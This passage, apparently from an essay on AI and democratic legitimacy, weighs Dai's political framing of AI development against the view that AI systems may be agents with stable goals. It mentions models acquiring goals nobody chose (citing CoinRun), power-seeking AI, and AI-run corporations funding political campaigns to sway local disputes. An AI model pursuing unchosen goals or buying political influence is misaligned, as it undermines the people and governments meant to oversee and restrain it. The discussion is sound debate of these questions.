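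Dai takes one standard of legitimacy from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who holds that each person must actively help form the general will and then commit to it. She takes another from the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks a democratic procedure is legitimate partly because it is likely to produce acceptable decisions. Dai admits that Rousseau's standard is very hard to meet, since people who take part in developing AI can rarely do more than state their preferences.

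The proposal also covers how people use AI. When organisations replaced human translators with software, translation errors had serious consequences in some asylum cases. Dai would ask who decided on the change and how the people subject to it could have more power over such decisions. These questions are useful whether or not the software wants anything, and there are people who can answer them.

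The case against her proposal is that something can be both an outcome of politics and an agent. A town's voters and officials decide what its schools teach, and those decisions partly shape the adults the pupils become. We can criticise the school board, but we still have to deal with the pupils themselves. If AI systems came to have stable goals, we would have to deal with them in a similar way. Some of those goals might be ones nobody chose, like the CoinRun program's, so even a fair process for choosing a model's values would not guarantee that the model had them.

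Dai objects that researchers who worry about power-seeking AI are too quick to infer from a system's growing capability that it has purposes of its own. But the worry requires only that a system keep pursuing some goal as circumstances change. A government facing such a system would need to know who built it and have a way to restrain it.

Arbel and colleagues expect humans to keep political control of A-corps, because only humans would vote. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, require licences for large A-corps, or tax them and share out the money. But companies influence politics by spending money, even though they cannot vote. An A-corp that needed the main street to stay open could pay for a campaign against closing it. It would then help settle the dispute, although the residents had never agreed that its goals should count.
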